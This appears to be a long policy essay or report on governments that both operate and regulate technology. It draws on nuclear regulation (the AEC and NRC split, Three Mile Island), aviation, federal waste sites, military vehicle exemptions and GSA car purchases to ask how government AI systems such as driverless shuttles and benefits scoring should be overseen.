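An AI system is also often easier to switch off than a water supply. A regulator can't credibly threaten to close the only water utility in town, but it could tell a benefits office to stop using a scoring model and have caseworkers decide instead. That threat is less credible once the office has laid off the caseworkers. So the second view, if it is right, should apply more strongly to AI that has replaced staff than to a pilot running alongside them.

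Konisky and Teodoro studied whether public bodies obey rules and whether regulators enforce them, not whether governments write weaker rules because they run power plants. Their results make it plausible that public operators would welcome weaker AI rules, but don't support the claim that they get them. The clearest evidence that governments get special treatment is that the law exempts them from some rules altogether.

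### State licences and federal drivers

In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Post Office employee who had driven a government mail truck without a Maryland driving licence. The state had arrested him while he was driving from Mount Airy, Maryland, to Washington, and a court had convicted and fined him. Getting the licence required an examination and a three-dollar fee.

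Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that Maryland had gone beyond applying a general rule of conduct to federal workers by ordering them to stop work until a state officer found them competent. The Post Office already had a duty to employ competent drivers, and Holmes held that courts must presume it had done so, which in effect let the operator vouch for its own safety.

The decision has limits. Holmes wrote that federal employees have no general immunity from state law and might well have to follow local rules such as those on how to turn at a street corner. Two justices dissented.

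By analogy, a state probably could not require the Postal Service to get a state permit before sending out its own driverless mail trucks, but it might be able to apply its traffic laws to them. A contractor may share some of this protection. In *Leslie Miller, Inc. v. Arkansas* (1956), the Court relied on *Johnson* in holding that Arkansas could not require a state licence from a company building on an Air Force base. Congress could remove the protection by agreeing to state licensing. Until Congress does, a state that demands detailed safety evidence from every private robotaxi company might get none from the federal government.

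### Military vehicles

*Johnson* protects federal operators from the states. A federal regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, also exempts military vehicles and equipment from all federal vehicle standards if they are made for the armed forces, sold directly to them, and built to the contract's specifications.

The military does not need to apply for the exemption, as NHTSA told a military buyer who asked about a truck whose windscreen glass did not meet the federal standard. The exemption also covers ordinary commercial vehicles that meet the same conditions, as Berndt (1975) told the Army on NHTSA's behalf in *FMVSR Interpretation*.

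In 1990 GSA, the federal government's main purchasing agency, asked NHTSA whether the exemption covered school buses bought solely for the Army. NHTSA said it did. It described the exemption as narrow and explained that when a military contract departs from a safety standard, the armed forces have presumably judged that they need a special capability more. That reasoning is hard to apply to a school bus, and NHTSA strongly recommended that the contract include the school-bus safety standards anyway, except where they conflicted with the intended use. But it could only recommend this, because the buyer's contract determined which standards the buses had to meet.

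Despite the exemption, the U.S. Army commits in *MIL-STD-1180B*, a military standard for vehicles, to following the intent of the federal safety standards as long as this does not degrade military characteristics that the Army itself considers essential.

Military vehicles are exempt from some other rules. In a 1999 letter, the Department of Transportation's hazardous-materials staff told the Air Force that the rules for moving dangerous goods do not apply to military vehicles that military personnel drive for purely military purposes. Other government agencies are also exempt when they carry such goods for non-commercial purposes.

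### The Army's driverless trucks

The Army is preparing to buy self-driving trucks. Its Autonomous Transport Vehicle System programme plans to convert the Army's heavy supply trucks rather than design new ones. In February 2025 officials hoped to have the system in the fleet by 2027 if budgets allowed, according to Breaking Defense's *Army picks Carnegie, Forterra for autonomous logistics truck prototyping* (2025). The Army later chose Carnegie Robotics over Forterra as the supplier. The target for delivering prototypes to a unit is the middle of fiscal year 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Army Picks Carnegie Robotics To Be Autonomy Provider For Heavy Logistics Trucks*.

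In June 2026 the Army asked only Carnegie to propose a ten-year production contract. The notice, in SamSearch's *Autonomous Transport Vehicle System (ATV-S)* (2026), describes trucks that can keep their place in a convoy, follow a planned route or be controlled remotely by a soldier.

If the Army buys these systems directly and to its own specifications, as it apparently intends, federal vehicle standards will not apply to them. This exemption may not make much difference to the software for now, because the existing standards mostly cover physical parts such as brakes, lights and glass. It would matter more if NHTSA adopted a standard for how automated vehicles must detect obstacles. A commercial truck would then have to meet that standard, while an Army truck on the same highway would have to meet only what the Army and Carnegie had agreed.

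The exemption could eventually cover everyday vehicles too. The armed forces have over 150,000 cars, vans and other non-tactical vehicles, most of which sit idle for 22 or 23 hours a day, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *Robotic Operation for Autonomous Delivery and Sustainment (ROADS)*. In May 2026 the unit, a Pentagon office that works with commercial technology companies, launched a $30 million prize challenge with the Army to find self-driving replacements.

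Nieberg (2026), in *The Army is testing self-driving vehicles at bases in Georgia and Texas*, reports that five companies or partnerships advanced to trials at Fort Benning and Fort Hood. The precautions at Fort Benning resemble those a careful city would take. People drive the vehicles while the companies map the routes, and a safety driver will stay aboard during rigorous testing before any fully driverless operation.

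The exemption presumably does not apply to the test vehicles yet, because the companies still own them and have not sold them to the Army. If the Army bought the same vans under a contract with its own specifications, they would probably become exempt, even if it used them only for non-combat tasks such as driving trainees to a ceremony. By contrast, the U.S. Department of Transportation tells applicants for its civilian demonstration grants that their projects must meet the applicable vehicle standards or have a detailed approach to compliance.

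### National security systems and the EU's AI Act

The Office of Management and Budget's 2025 memorandum on federal AI has a similar gap, because it does not cover AI that is part of a national security system. By law, this term includes systems for intelligence work, for commanding forces and for weapons. It also includes systems critical to military missions, but not routine business applications such as payroll and logistics. The memorandum would therefore probably cover a program that sends driverless vans around a base, but not one that guides trucks in a combat convoy. Agencies generally decide for themselves which of their systems count as national security systems. The Pentagon has its own policies for the systems that the memorandum leaves out, but it both writes those policies and runs the systems.

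The European Union's AI Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the purpose, so it covers a private contractor as well as an army. If a police force starts using a military system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to that use.

The Act gives civilian public authorities extra time to bring existing high-risk AI systems into compliance, but it is more lenient towards existing systems intended for other users. The duties for high-risk AI were originally due to begin mostly in August 2026. An amendment that year moved them to December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as deciding who gets benefits, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Systems already in use by those dates do not have to comply unless someone significantly changes their design, except that systems intended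 for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if nobody changes them.

A benefits office with an old scoring system gets up to two years and eight months longer to comply than an office that buys a new one. But a bank with an equally old credit-scoring system might never have to comply. The postponement shortened the public authorities' extra time because it delayed the start of the duties but not the 2030 deadline. The Act's rules on fines fit the second view better, because each member state decides how far regulators may fine its public bodies.

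### Suing the government

Someone injured by a private shuttle can sue the company, but the US government can be sued only if it consents. In the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, Congress consented to many claims over the negligence of federal employees. The act does not allow punitive damages or jury trials, and it does not cover the negligence of independent contractors, whom an injured person has to sue separately.

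The Act also excludes claims about "discretionary" decisions, meaning those that involve policy judgment. An agency might argue that choosing a driverless shuttle, or deciding how much testing it needed, was such a decision. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that this exclusion does not apply when officials violate a specific, mandatory federal rule, because such a rule leaves them no choice to make.

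This gives a government operator an interest in vague rules. If a regulation requires an agency to withdraw a shuttle after three hard stops in a day, a passenger hurt on the fourth may have a claim. The passenger probably has no claim if a guideline only asks the agency to consider withdrawing the shuttle when appropriate. Government lawyers reviewing the draft would notice the difference.

Soldiers have even fewer options. Since *Feres v. United States* (1950), they have generally been unable to sue the government for injuries connected with their service, which might well include those from a driverless van crash on the way to training. They could try suing the manufacturer, but in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) the Supreme Court protected some military suppliers if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of dangers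 it knew about. The contract specifications that exempt a vehicle from NHTSA's standards may therefore also help protect its maker in court.

These exemptions do not clearly support the second view. Some have good reasons, since an armored truck can't always use ordinary glass and a state shouldn't be able to stop the mail. An exemption also removes much of the operator's interest in weakening the general rule. The Army loses little when NHTSA tightens standards that don't apply to Army trucks. The people at risk are those who ride in exempt vehicles or share the road with them. But the Army's experience is less likely to improve the standards, because the Army has no need to discuss them with NHTSA.

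### Voters, auditors and disclosure laws

Defenders of public operators reply that these operators face pressures of their own, including the lack of profit. Wilson himself observed in *Bureaucracy: What Government Agencies Do and Why They Do It* (1989) that agencies cannot lawfully keep their earnings for the private benefit of their members. A company that postpones a safety repair may keep the savings as profit, but a transit manager who does so gets no bonus, and the council may cut next year's budget by the same amount.

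Public operators also have to answer to voters. A mayor who launched a shuttle can lose an election after a bad crash, so she will want to avoid one. Pressure from voters probably works better for shuttles than for benefit scoring, because the evening news covers crashes but not missing impact assessments. It may also encourage a mayor to delay bad news until after the vote.

Auditors can examine government AI systems that voters pay no attention to. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) published the weaknesses it found in federal AI purchases, and no public auditor routinely does the same for a private company's software. But GAO's recommendations aren't binding.

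Disclosure laws let a journalist request the maintenance records of a city's shuttle, but usually not those of a private fleet. However, the city can only hand over records that exist and that it holds. When Brauneis and Goodman asked agencies about their algorithms, the agencies often didn't have the records.

People can also bring constitutional claims against a government that they can't bring against a company. Eric Loomis could argue that COMPAS violated his right to due process because a court had used it to sentence him. He lost, but a job applicant rejected by a private employer's software could not make that argument. This may be one reason Koppell found courts more active in his public cases.

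The legal scholar Magill points out that agencies also routinely adopt rules that limit their own choices, or promise hearings and appeals, when no law requires it. The Army's policy of following the intent of the vehicle standards is an example. But an agency can usually withdraw such a commitment more easily than a company can escape a binding rule, so it offers less protection to the people who rely on it.

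Konisky and Teodoro's results already include the effect of most of these pressures. The public hospitals and water utilities in their data answered to elected officials and auditors throughout the period and were generally subject to disclosure laws, yet they still broke the rules somewhat more often than private ones. Public scrutiny may have kept the difference small, at about one extra noncompliant plant or hospital in a hundred, but it did not eliminate it. The difference was largest for missed samples and late reports, which voters are least likely to notice.

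## Third view: keep both roles but separate them

Wilson and Rachal thought that a government serious about regulation might have to let companies run its services. On the third view, a government can keep running AI systems as long as one body operates them and another regulates them, the regulator can penalise the operator, and the operator publishes its records so that the regulator and everyone else can learn from them.

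The city with the braking fault would have to publish its full record of the problem. A regulator outside the transit agency could then fine the city or take its shuttles off the road without asking the official who launched them. Publication is meant to preserve the knowledge valued under the first view, and the threat of a penalty is meant to counter the interest that is a concern under the second.

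Congress has tried versions of this with nuclear reactors, aviation and hazardous waste.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run what was almost a government monopoly on nuclear technology. In 1954 Congress opened the technology to private companies. It told the AEC both to promote the new industry and to protect the public from it, while the AEC continued making nuclear weapons. Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999*, an official history, calls these functions "in many respects inseparable and incompatible". Commissioner Willard Libby warned in 1955 that "unnecessary regulation" might kill the industry before it could benefit anyone.

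In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. Engineers had much less experience with this design than with ordinary reactors. The Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC's) advisory committee of outside experts reported that it had too little information to be confident that the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The AEC withheld this report from its congressional oversight committee and from the governor of Michigan (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2025). The AEC's chairman attended the groundbreaking ceremony while the licence application was still under review. The AEC gave the project a conditional construction permit.

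Tests at the AEC's own site in Idaho in late 1970 and early 1971 were more revealing. If a pipe breaks in a reactor, an emergency system should flood the core with water before the core melts. Researchers heated a model core nine inches long, let its cooling water escape through a break, and turned on the emergency supply. Steam pressure blocked the new water, and about 90% of it ran out through the same break without reaching the core. A real core was 12 feet long and differed in other ways, so the tests didn't prove that real systems would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and from its congressional overseers. At the time, utilities wanted faster licensing, and the AEC's chairman was asking President Nixon to support a new breeder reactor.

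I think this case supports both of the earlier views. The government found the problem because it ran its own experiments. A rule requiring companies to report accidents would not have revealed it, since no commercial plant had yet had this kind of accident. But the agency that found the problem also had a reason to hide it.

The AEC had already tried separating promotion from safety internally. In 1961 it took its regulatory staff out of the general manager's office and gave them a director who reported to the commissioners. Two years later it moved them to a different town. However, the same commissioners were still in charge of both functions when the Idaho results came in.

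Walker criticizes the AEC but also credits its regulatory staff with making cautious assumptions and imposing requirements that the industry opposed. His evidence that the dual role damaged the AEC's credibility is stronger than his evidence that it made reactors dangerous.

By the early 1970s, critics were comparing the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse. But the final push to split it came partly from people who wanted more reactors. During the energy crisis of 1973–74, Nixon asked Congress for a new agency that could focus on licensing nuclear plants, and presumably license them faster. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulating civilian nuclear power. A second agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, took over weapons and promoting nuclear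 power.

### Three Mile Island

The split was soon tested in March 1979, when a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, operators misread the signs, and about half of a reactor's core melted. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the AEC's "old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC, especially among key officials below the top level. The NRC was reluctant to apply new safety standards to plants it had already licensed. Its inspectors often failed to make independent checks, and the agency relied heavily on the industry's own records.

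The NRC had a great deal of information about how plants were running, but no systematic way of looking for patterns in it. Walker notes that similar malfunctions had happened at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together and passed on the warning. After the accident, the NRC set up an office to analyse operating data and stationed at least two inspectors at each site.

Three Mile Island is therefore evidence that creating a separate regulator isn't enough. Nobody knows how an undivided AEC would have handled the same plant, so the accident doesn't show that the split made things worse. The President's Commission recommended an independent agency rather than reuniting the functions. A single administrator from outside the NRC would run the agency and could bring in new staff.

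Later critics thought the old attitude had survived. The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight argued in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* that the NRC had let significant safety problems fester for nearly twenty years.

### The reactors that the split left out

The 1974 Act did not give the NRC authority over defense nuclear facilities, and the Energy Department kept regulating its own research and weapons reactors. Until recently, this self-regulation covered only a few reactors on government land.

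In May 2025 President Trump ordered the department to approve at least three experimental reactors built by private companies, and aimed to have them running by July 4, 2026. The companies do not need an NRC licence for these reactors, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE fast tracks test reactor projects* (2025). In Michigan Public's *Trump's rush to build nuclear reactors across the U.S. raises safety worries* (2025), Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, called the AEC's old dual role "a very strong conflict of interest" and said the new programme was "how to have an accident".

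The department then rewrote its safety orders and shared them with the companies but not the public, according to NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026). The rewrite cut over 750 pages, leaving the orders at about a third of their original length. It dropped the principle that operators should keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, even when they are already below the legal limit. The earlier orders had prohibited most radioactive discharges into public sewers, but the new ones said only that companies should avoid them. The department said it had cut unnecessary burdens without jeopardising safety. It published the orders a month after NPR revealed them.

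Some of these changes may be sensible. Kathryn Huff, who used to run the department's nuclear energy office, told NPR that the principle on radiation doses was worth reconsidering, but that she would have wanted a public discussion of the looser rules. The department could avoid one because the law lets it change its internal orders without public comment. A separate regulator could also write weak rules, but it would not have had a presidential deadline to get these reactors running.

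### Aviation: a new mandate for the same agency

Congress made a much smaller change in aviation. From 1958, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to promote civil aviation as well as regulate its safety. In May 1996, ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people aboard. Critics blamed the FAA's two duties, as Flying's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?* recounts. That October, the *Federal Aviation Reauthorization Act of 1996* removed the duty to promote the industry.

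This may have changed little in practice. Mary Schiavo, a former inspector general of the Department of Transportation, said lawmakers had replaced "promote" with "encourage" and added a footnote saying they did not intend to change how the FAA worked. Her remarks come from a PBS page quoted in an online pilots' forum, under the heading *The FAA's mission has changed awhile back regarding "promoting aviation"*, so they are weak evidence of what Congress meant. US airline crashes became much rarer over the following decades, but aircraft, training and the sharing of safety data also improved, so it is hard to tell whether the new wording had any effect.

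The FAA also remained an operator. It employs the controllers who direct aircraft and runs their equipment. One branch, the Air Traffic Organization, provides this service, and a separate office, the Air Traffic Safety Oversight Service, checks its safety. Both answer to the FAA administrator. The oversight office can demand corrections, but a fine would only move money within the FAA. Under Hood and Scott's definition, this oversight is probably closer to management than to regulation.

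Canada went further in 1996, when it sold its air traffic control system to a non-profit company, Nav Canada. The transport ministry now regulates the company from outside.

### Federal waste sites and state fines

In the third case, Congress left the operator in place and let outsiders punish it. The Energy Department owned a badly contaminated uranium plant at Fernald, Ohio. The state sought fines for past violations of water and hazardous-waste laws, but the department argued that a state could not fine the federal government unless Congress had consented. In April 1992 the Supreme Court agreed that Congress had not consented, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992).

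Six months later, Congress gave it for hazardous waste in the Federal Facility Compliance Act. States can now sue federal agencies over waste violations and collect fines. The Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) *Federal Facilities Compliance Act Table* adds that EPA must take enforcement action against federal agencies in the same circumstances as against anyone else. An agency can meet the head of EPA before an order becomes final. EPA must also inspect federal sites that treat, store or dispose of hazardous waste, at the site's expense.

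The Act deals with a problem from the previous section, that fining a public body merely takes money from the public. States must generally spend the fines on environmental projects or enforcement, according to the text of the law on PocketLaw. The public still pays, but the money goes towards addressing the kind of harm that the violation caused.

Congress also limited the Act in several ways. The Act did not change the Clean Water Act, so the Court's ruling against state fines for past water violations still stood. Congress gave the Energy Department three years before it could face fines for storing waste that was both radioactive and chemically hazardous, and longer if it followed an approved plan. Under the text in OpenJurist's *42 USC 6961*, federal employees, but not their agencies, can face criminal penalties, and the president can exempt a site if this is in the country's "paramount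 interest".

Konisky and Teodoro's formula helps explain what such a law can achieve. In the earlier example, a city didn't buy a sensor because complying would cost $140,000, while violating the rule would cost only $90,000 on average. If the city were immune from fines, a violation would cost it only the $10,000 in other losses. Suppose a new law removed this immunity and the regulator became as willing to fine cities as companies, so that the chance of the $200,000 fine was 50% rather than the earlier 40%. A violation would then cost $110,000 on average, still less than complying, so the city wouldn't buy the sensor unless the fine exceeded $260,000.

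So public and private operators may not comply equally even if a regulator treats them the same. If public managers find it harder to raise money for safety, the regulator may have to fine public operators more heavily, or a legislature may have to set money aside for compliance, though neither is likely to be popular.

Comparing federal sites' behaviour before and after 1992 would be useful, but recorded violations would be a poor measure. The Act allowed fines but also required more inspections, and inspectors find more violations when they visit more often, even at sites that are improving.

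### What separation costs

An overseer can be an office inside the agency, a separate agency, an independent auditor or a court. The table gives rough judgments of each option's drawbacks, since nobody in these cases measured them on a common scale.

| Overseer | Power over the operator | Lost knowledge | Delay | Extra staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal office | Can object, but the agency's head can overrule it | Little | Usually short | A small team |
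| Separate agency | Can refuse permission, order changes or impose fines, if the law allows | A lot, unless the operator shares its records | Long for unfamiliar designs | A second set of engineers |
| Independent auditor | Can publish findings and recommendations | Some, because auditors visit only occasionally | Little, because the audit usually comes afterwards | A few specialists |
| Court | Can order compliance or award money | Most, because judges depend on what the parties present | Often years | Lawyers and expert witnesses |

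Reactor reviews require many experts. NPR reported that about 30 Energy Department experts were reviewing 11 designs, helped by about a dozen people on loan from the NRC. Lending staff saves money and spreads knowledge, but some of these people could later have to judge commercial versions of reactors they helped approve.

A rule the NRC finalised in October 2026 offers another way to recover knowledge that separation would otherwise lose. Companies applying for a commercial licence can now use test data from reactor projects at the Energy Department or the Pentagon. They must still prove that they meet the NRC's requirements, and must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test Data* (2026). The NRC had earlier told NPR that if the department's safety analysis was sound,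 it would "build on that work, not repeat it". Macfarlane thinks the NRC must do its own analysis. Repeating every test would waste much of what the government has learned, but accepting the results unchecked would bring back the conflict of interest.

NHTSA could adopt a similar rule for shuttles. A supplier could submit one city's records when seeking approval for a standard model, as long as it listed what would be different elsewhere, such as the streets, the weather and the software version. The software version would be the hardest to deal with, because a supplier can change a shuttle's behaviour overnight, and records from March may not apply to the software running in June.

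Public hearings are slow. After the Idaho tests, the AEC held 135 days of hearings on emergency cooling over a year and a half, producing more than 22,000 pages of transcript. Walker describes the resulting rule changes as small but important. An AI supplier might release several new versions during hearings that long.

Courts can also be slow, as when Ohio spent about six years fighting over Fernald. But a court can change an agency's behaviour quickly when the legal duty is clear. In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC had misread a law requiring it to consider environmental harm. The AEC announced the next month that it would not appeal, a retreat that no internal office could have forced on the commissioners.

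Auditors cost less, and giving them access to the operator's files reduces the knowledge lost by separating the two roles. The Government Accountability Office works for Congress, so the president can't tell it what to find when it audits an agency's AI, but its recommendations aren't binding.

### Does a separate regulator know enough?

Companies building new reactors say the NRC doesn't understand them. Isaiah Taylor, who runs the start-up Valar Atomics, told NPR that the NRC was "not built for R&D" and that developers have to turn reactors on to learn about them. The Energy Department's laboratories have run reactors for this purpose for decades.

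The case of Oklo, another start-up, is harder to interpret. In 2022 the NRC rejected its application because of "significant information gaps" about possible accidents and safety systems. The Energy Department later accepted a test version of the same design into its programme. Oklo pointed out that the government had once run a similar reactor, so the department may know things about the design that the NRC doesn't. But the NRC's complaint was that Oklo had left out information, which a regulator can notice without having run a reactor.

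A separate regulator can also be too cautious. The public will blame the NRC for an accident but probably not for a safe reactor that nobody built. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, by Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, describes five decades of attempts to reform the NRC. Nixon wanted a separate agency partly to speed up licensing, and half a century later Trump had test reactors bypass that agency because he thought it was too slow. A regulator of benefit-scoring systems could also become too cautious if it counted every wrong accusation of fraud but didn't measure how long people waited for their money.

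### When both bodies answer to one president

Separation within the US federal government weakened in 2026. Congress had long tried to protect some regulators from political pressure by letting the president remove their members only for specified reasons, such as neglect of duty. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not restrict the president in this way. The case concerned a member of the Federal Trade Commission, but the holding covers "so-called independent executive agencies" in general, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). On the same day, the Court ruled for a Federal Reserve official whom Trump had tried to fire, but only because she had not had a chance to argue her case, as Bomboy's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026) explains.

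The NRC was under pressure before this ruling. Trump had fired its former chair, Christopher Hanson, in 2025 and had ordered the agency to license reactors faster. Its current chair, Ho Nieh, has defended its autonomy while agreeing that the demand for electricity requires quicker decisions. The headline of Acharya (2026), *'Independence does not mean isolation'*, comes from his remarks.

The ruling makes little difference to shuttles, because FTA and NHTSA were already under the same secretary. NHTSA halted a group of public shuttles in 2020 despite that arrangement. But the ruling means that if Congress creates a federal AI regulator, it can no longer protect the regulator's leaders from being fired by the president, who also runs the agencies they regulate. Separate agencies would still help somewhat, because a president who wanted to overrule the regulator might have to fire someone in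 public. For stronger independence, Congress would have to rely on its own auditors, the courts or the states.

### Applying the model to government AI

Congress could use the Federal Facility Compliance Act, a waste law, as a model. It could let states fine federal agencies that put a high-impact AI system into service without testing it, and make each agency pay for outside inspections. This would be a large change from current practice, in which each agency's Chief AI Officer both promotes AI and oversees its risks. It would also be harder to enforce than the waste law, since unfairness is harder to measure than a leak. Inspectors would need access to the system and the right to run tests on it.

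The European Union has applied part of the model to its own institutions. Under the AI Act, the European Data Protection Supervisor, an independent body, oversees their use of AI and can fine them up to €1.5 million for a prohibited use. A large company can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for the same violation. Fines on the institutions must not affect their effective operation, and the money goes into the general EU budget, which also funds most of the institutions. The EU has set a much smaller maximum fine for its institutions than for large companies, although by Konisky and Teodoro's reasoning a public body may need a larger fine than a company before it changes its behaviour.

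## Do a government's purchases set standards for everyone? The federal car fleet

A government that runs a fleet can demand safer vehicles from its suppliers without waiting for a regulator. The US government has tried this twice with ordinary cars. In 1964 Congress told GSA, the federal purchasing agency, to set safety requirements for the cars the government bought, and regulators soon drew on those requirements for the first national standards. Twenty years later GSA ordered 5,000 cars with air bags, when hardly any American cars had them.

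### The Roberts Act

Representative Kenneth Roberts of Alabama opened hearings on car safety in 1956. Carmakers generally thought safety depended on educating drivers, according to *An Analysis of Industry Responses to Federal Regulations in Safety Requirements* (Bunch and Kubacki, 1978), a study for NHTSA. Congress was not yet ready to tell private companies how to build cars, but it could decide which cars the government would buy. President Johnson signed Roberts's bill on government car purchases in August 1964.

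The Roberts Act, *Public Law 88-515* (1964), barred the federal government from buying passenger vehicles without the safety devices that the head of GSA required. It exempted vehicles designed for combat or field training. GSA had a year to publish its first requirements. The ban would start one year and ninety days after publication, and any later change would take effect after the same delay, presumably so that carmakers could retool. The ban is still law, as Title 40, §17102 of the U.S. Code.

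A 1949 law already allowed GSA to write specifications for its purchases. But according to Weingroff's *President Dwight D Eisenhower and the Federal Role in Highway Safety*, a Federal Highway Administration history, GSA had asked only for equipment that carmakers already offered as standard or optional. This let it choose safer cars from those on sale, but didn't lead carmakers to design safer ones.

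On June 30, 1965, GSA published 17 requirements for 1967 models. Some kept people in place during a crash, such as anchorages for seats and seat belts. Others made the car's interior less dangerous to hit, with a padded dashboard, recessed instruments, and a steering wheel and column that absorbed impact. Most of the rest helped drivers avoid crashes, including dual brakes, backup lights, an outside mirror and a standard order of gears on automatic transmissions. GSA also required exhaust emission controls, which was a broad interpretation of "passenger safety".

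### From GSA's list to the national standards

On September 9, 1966, Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which covered new cars for all buyers. The first national standards were due by January 31, 1967. William Haddon, the doctor Johnson chose to run the new safety agency, NHTSA's forerunner, took office on November 9, which left him less than three months to meet the deadline.

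Bunch and Kubacki write that GSA was one of two sources the agency generally relied on for its first group of standards. In a later study of passenger-car safety, GAO described the standards issued in 1967 and 1968 as essentially adapted from earlier government standards. For fuel leaks, the regulators adopted GSA's standard and added a requirement for the fuel tank's connections.

In October 1966 a British transport minister told Parliament that the coming American rules might include some of the 26 features that the US government then required in its own cars (Hansard, 1966). GSA's list had evidently grown by nine in little more than a year.

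Much of the content of GSA's requirements came from outside the agency. According to GAO, performance standards and test methods from bodies such as the Society of Automotive Engineers had shaped many of them. Bunch and Kubacki say that carmakers did all the research behind the national standard for steering columns. GSA contributed by choosing among existing ideas and making them a condition of sale.

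The dates make this weak evidence that governments learn by operating things. Under the Roberts Act's timetable, the ban on buying cars without the 17 features began around September 28, 1966, nearly three weeks after Johnson signed the law requiring national standards. The government can hardly have driven any cars built to the full list before regulators started copying from it, so they got a usable text from GSA but learned little from its fleet.

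GSA's purchases don't seem to have brought about the 1966 Act either. *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021) attributes the Act largely to Ralph Nader, whose book *Unsafe at Any Speed* attacked the carmakers, and to General Motors, which hired private detectives to discredit him. Senators found out, GM's president apologised at a televised hearing, and the vehicle safety bill passed the Senate 76 to 0. GSA's list made the new law easier to carry out, but Congress would probably have passed the law without it.

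The standards seem to have done a lot of good. GAO estimated, with many caveats, that those introduced up through the 1970 model year may have saved about 28,000 lives by the end of 1974. GSA deserves only part of the credit. About 30 states, for example, had required front seat belts in new cars by the 1966 model year.

### When only one company bid

GSA could influence only carmakers that wanted its business. Most of the time carmakers did want it, because profit per car rises steeply once a factory has made enough cars. They also liked the exposure their cars got in government service, according to Automotive Fleet's *A Look at the Big Fleet*. For both reasons, they were willing to sell to the government very cheaply.

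By early 1968 this arrangement was breaking down. For ten years, the law had capped the price of a federal sedan at $1,500, while dealers were paying more than $1,900 for cars of the size GSA wanted. When GSA asked for 3,177 sedans, it received one offer, from American Motors, instead of the usual three or four (Walberg, 1968, *Government's Costly Requirements for Its Own Cars Hindering Sales*). The order cost about $4.5 million, or roughly $1,400 a car. Senator Abraham Ribicoff suggested that Ford, GM and Chrysler were quietly boycotting the government, and GSA considered switching to compact cars, possibly foreign ones.

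Walberg, writing in a trade magazine for fleet managers, blamed stringent safety standards as well as the price limit. But by 1968 the national standards were raising the cost of cars for everyone. Private buyers could pay the difference, but Congress had told GSA to demand safer cars without letting it pay more for them, so the price limit was probably the bigger problem.

GSA had also stopped setting requirements above the national minimum. A National Transportation Safety Board study adopted on June 3, 1970, *Roles of General Services Administration and Department of Transportation*, recommended that it start again, using grades and labels for safety performance. Under the Board's proposal, the Department of Transportation would draw on GSA's experience with the better cars when it raised the standards for everyone, and would consider giving ordinary buyers the same grades. The two agencies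 had signed an agreement to cooperate in March 1967, but the Board evidently thought they weren't making full use of it.

Under this plan, GSA would run the advanced cars first and the regulators would study how they performed, a kind of learning that the Roberts Act had not produced. The Board could only recommend the plan. The government probably came closest to trying it in the 1980s, with air bags.

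### The air-bag purchase

In 1979 the government planned to require automatic protection in all cars made after September 1, 1983, according to GAO's *Passive Restraints for Automobile Occupants* (1979). Carmakers could use air bags or automatic seat belts, both of which work without the occupant doing anything. The Reagan administration revoked the requirement in 1981, and the Supreme Court held in 1983 that the revocation was unlawful.

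Meanwhile, Gerald Carmen, Reagan's head of GSA, was trying to buy cars with safety equipment that the regulators had declined to require. In Nader's early 1984 newspaper column *Government Could Become Nation's Shrewdest Consumer*, Carmen describes using GSA's buying power to stimulate safer products for the whole country. He had been pressing carmakers to fit stronger bumpers and high-mounted brake lights to GSA's fleet of 84,000 vehicles, and now he wanted 5,000 cars with air bags. General Motors opposed the specification. Only Ford bid, according to a later column by Nader, who says he persuaded Carmen to try air bags.

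This time GSA didn't have to find the extra money, because NHTSA paid for the air bags. They cost an estimated $1,050 per car, or about $5.25 million in total. Congress asked its auditor, GAO, to review the project, and *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984) found that NHTSA had the legal authority to run it and that Ford did not appear to gain an undue advantage. GAO also warned that the fleet would be too small to provide statistically significant evidence that air bags reduced deaths and injuries. The fleet could still provide useful information about whether the industry could make air bags, how reliable they were, and whether drivers would accept them.

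Elizabeth Dole, the Secretary of Transportation, marked the delivery of the Ford Tempos on February 7, 1985. In *Delivery of Ford Airbag Cars*, she said she hoped that carmakers would offer air bags to the public and that private fleets would buy them (Dole 1985). NHTSA, the agency that writes vehicle standards, would send investigators to analyse any crashes. It was therefore collecting the fleet's results itself, which solved the problem many public operators have in getting their results to the regulator.

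It also gave NHTSA a stake in good results. According to Vernon Roberts (1989), the NHTSA official who reported the results, the purpose was to demonstrate that air bags would protect people without significant operational problems, which is slightly different from testing whether they would.

### What happened in the crashes

NHTSA sent Roberts's *Crash Experience of Government Sponsored Air Bag Vehicles Through March 31, 1989* to Senator Harry Reid, who had forwarded a letter about disconnecting air bags. The results cover the original Tempos, 300 more that the Defense Department bought, 1,500 that GSA bought in 1987, and state police cars that NHTSA had paid to retrofit with air bags.

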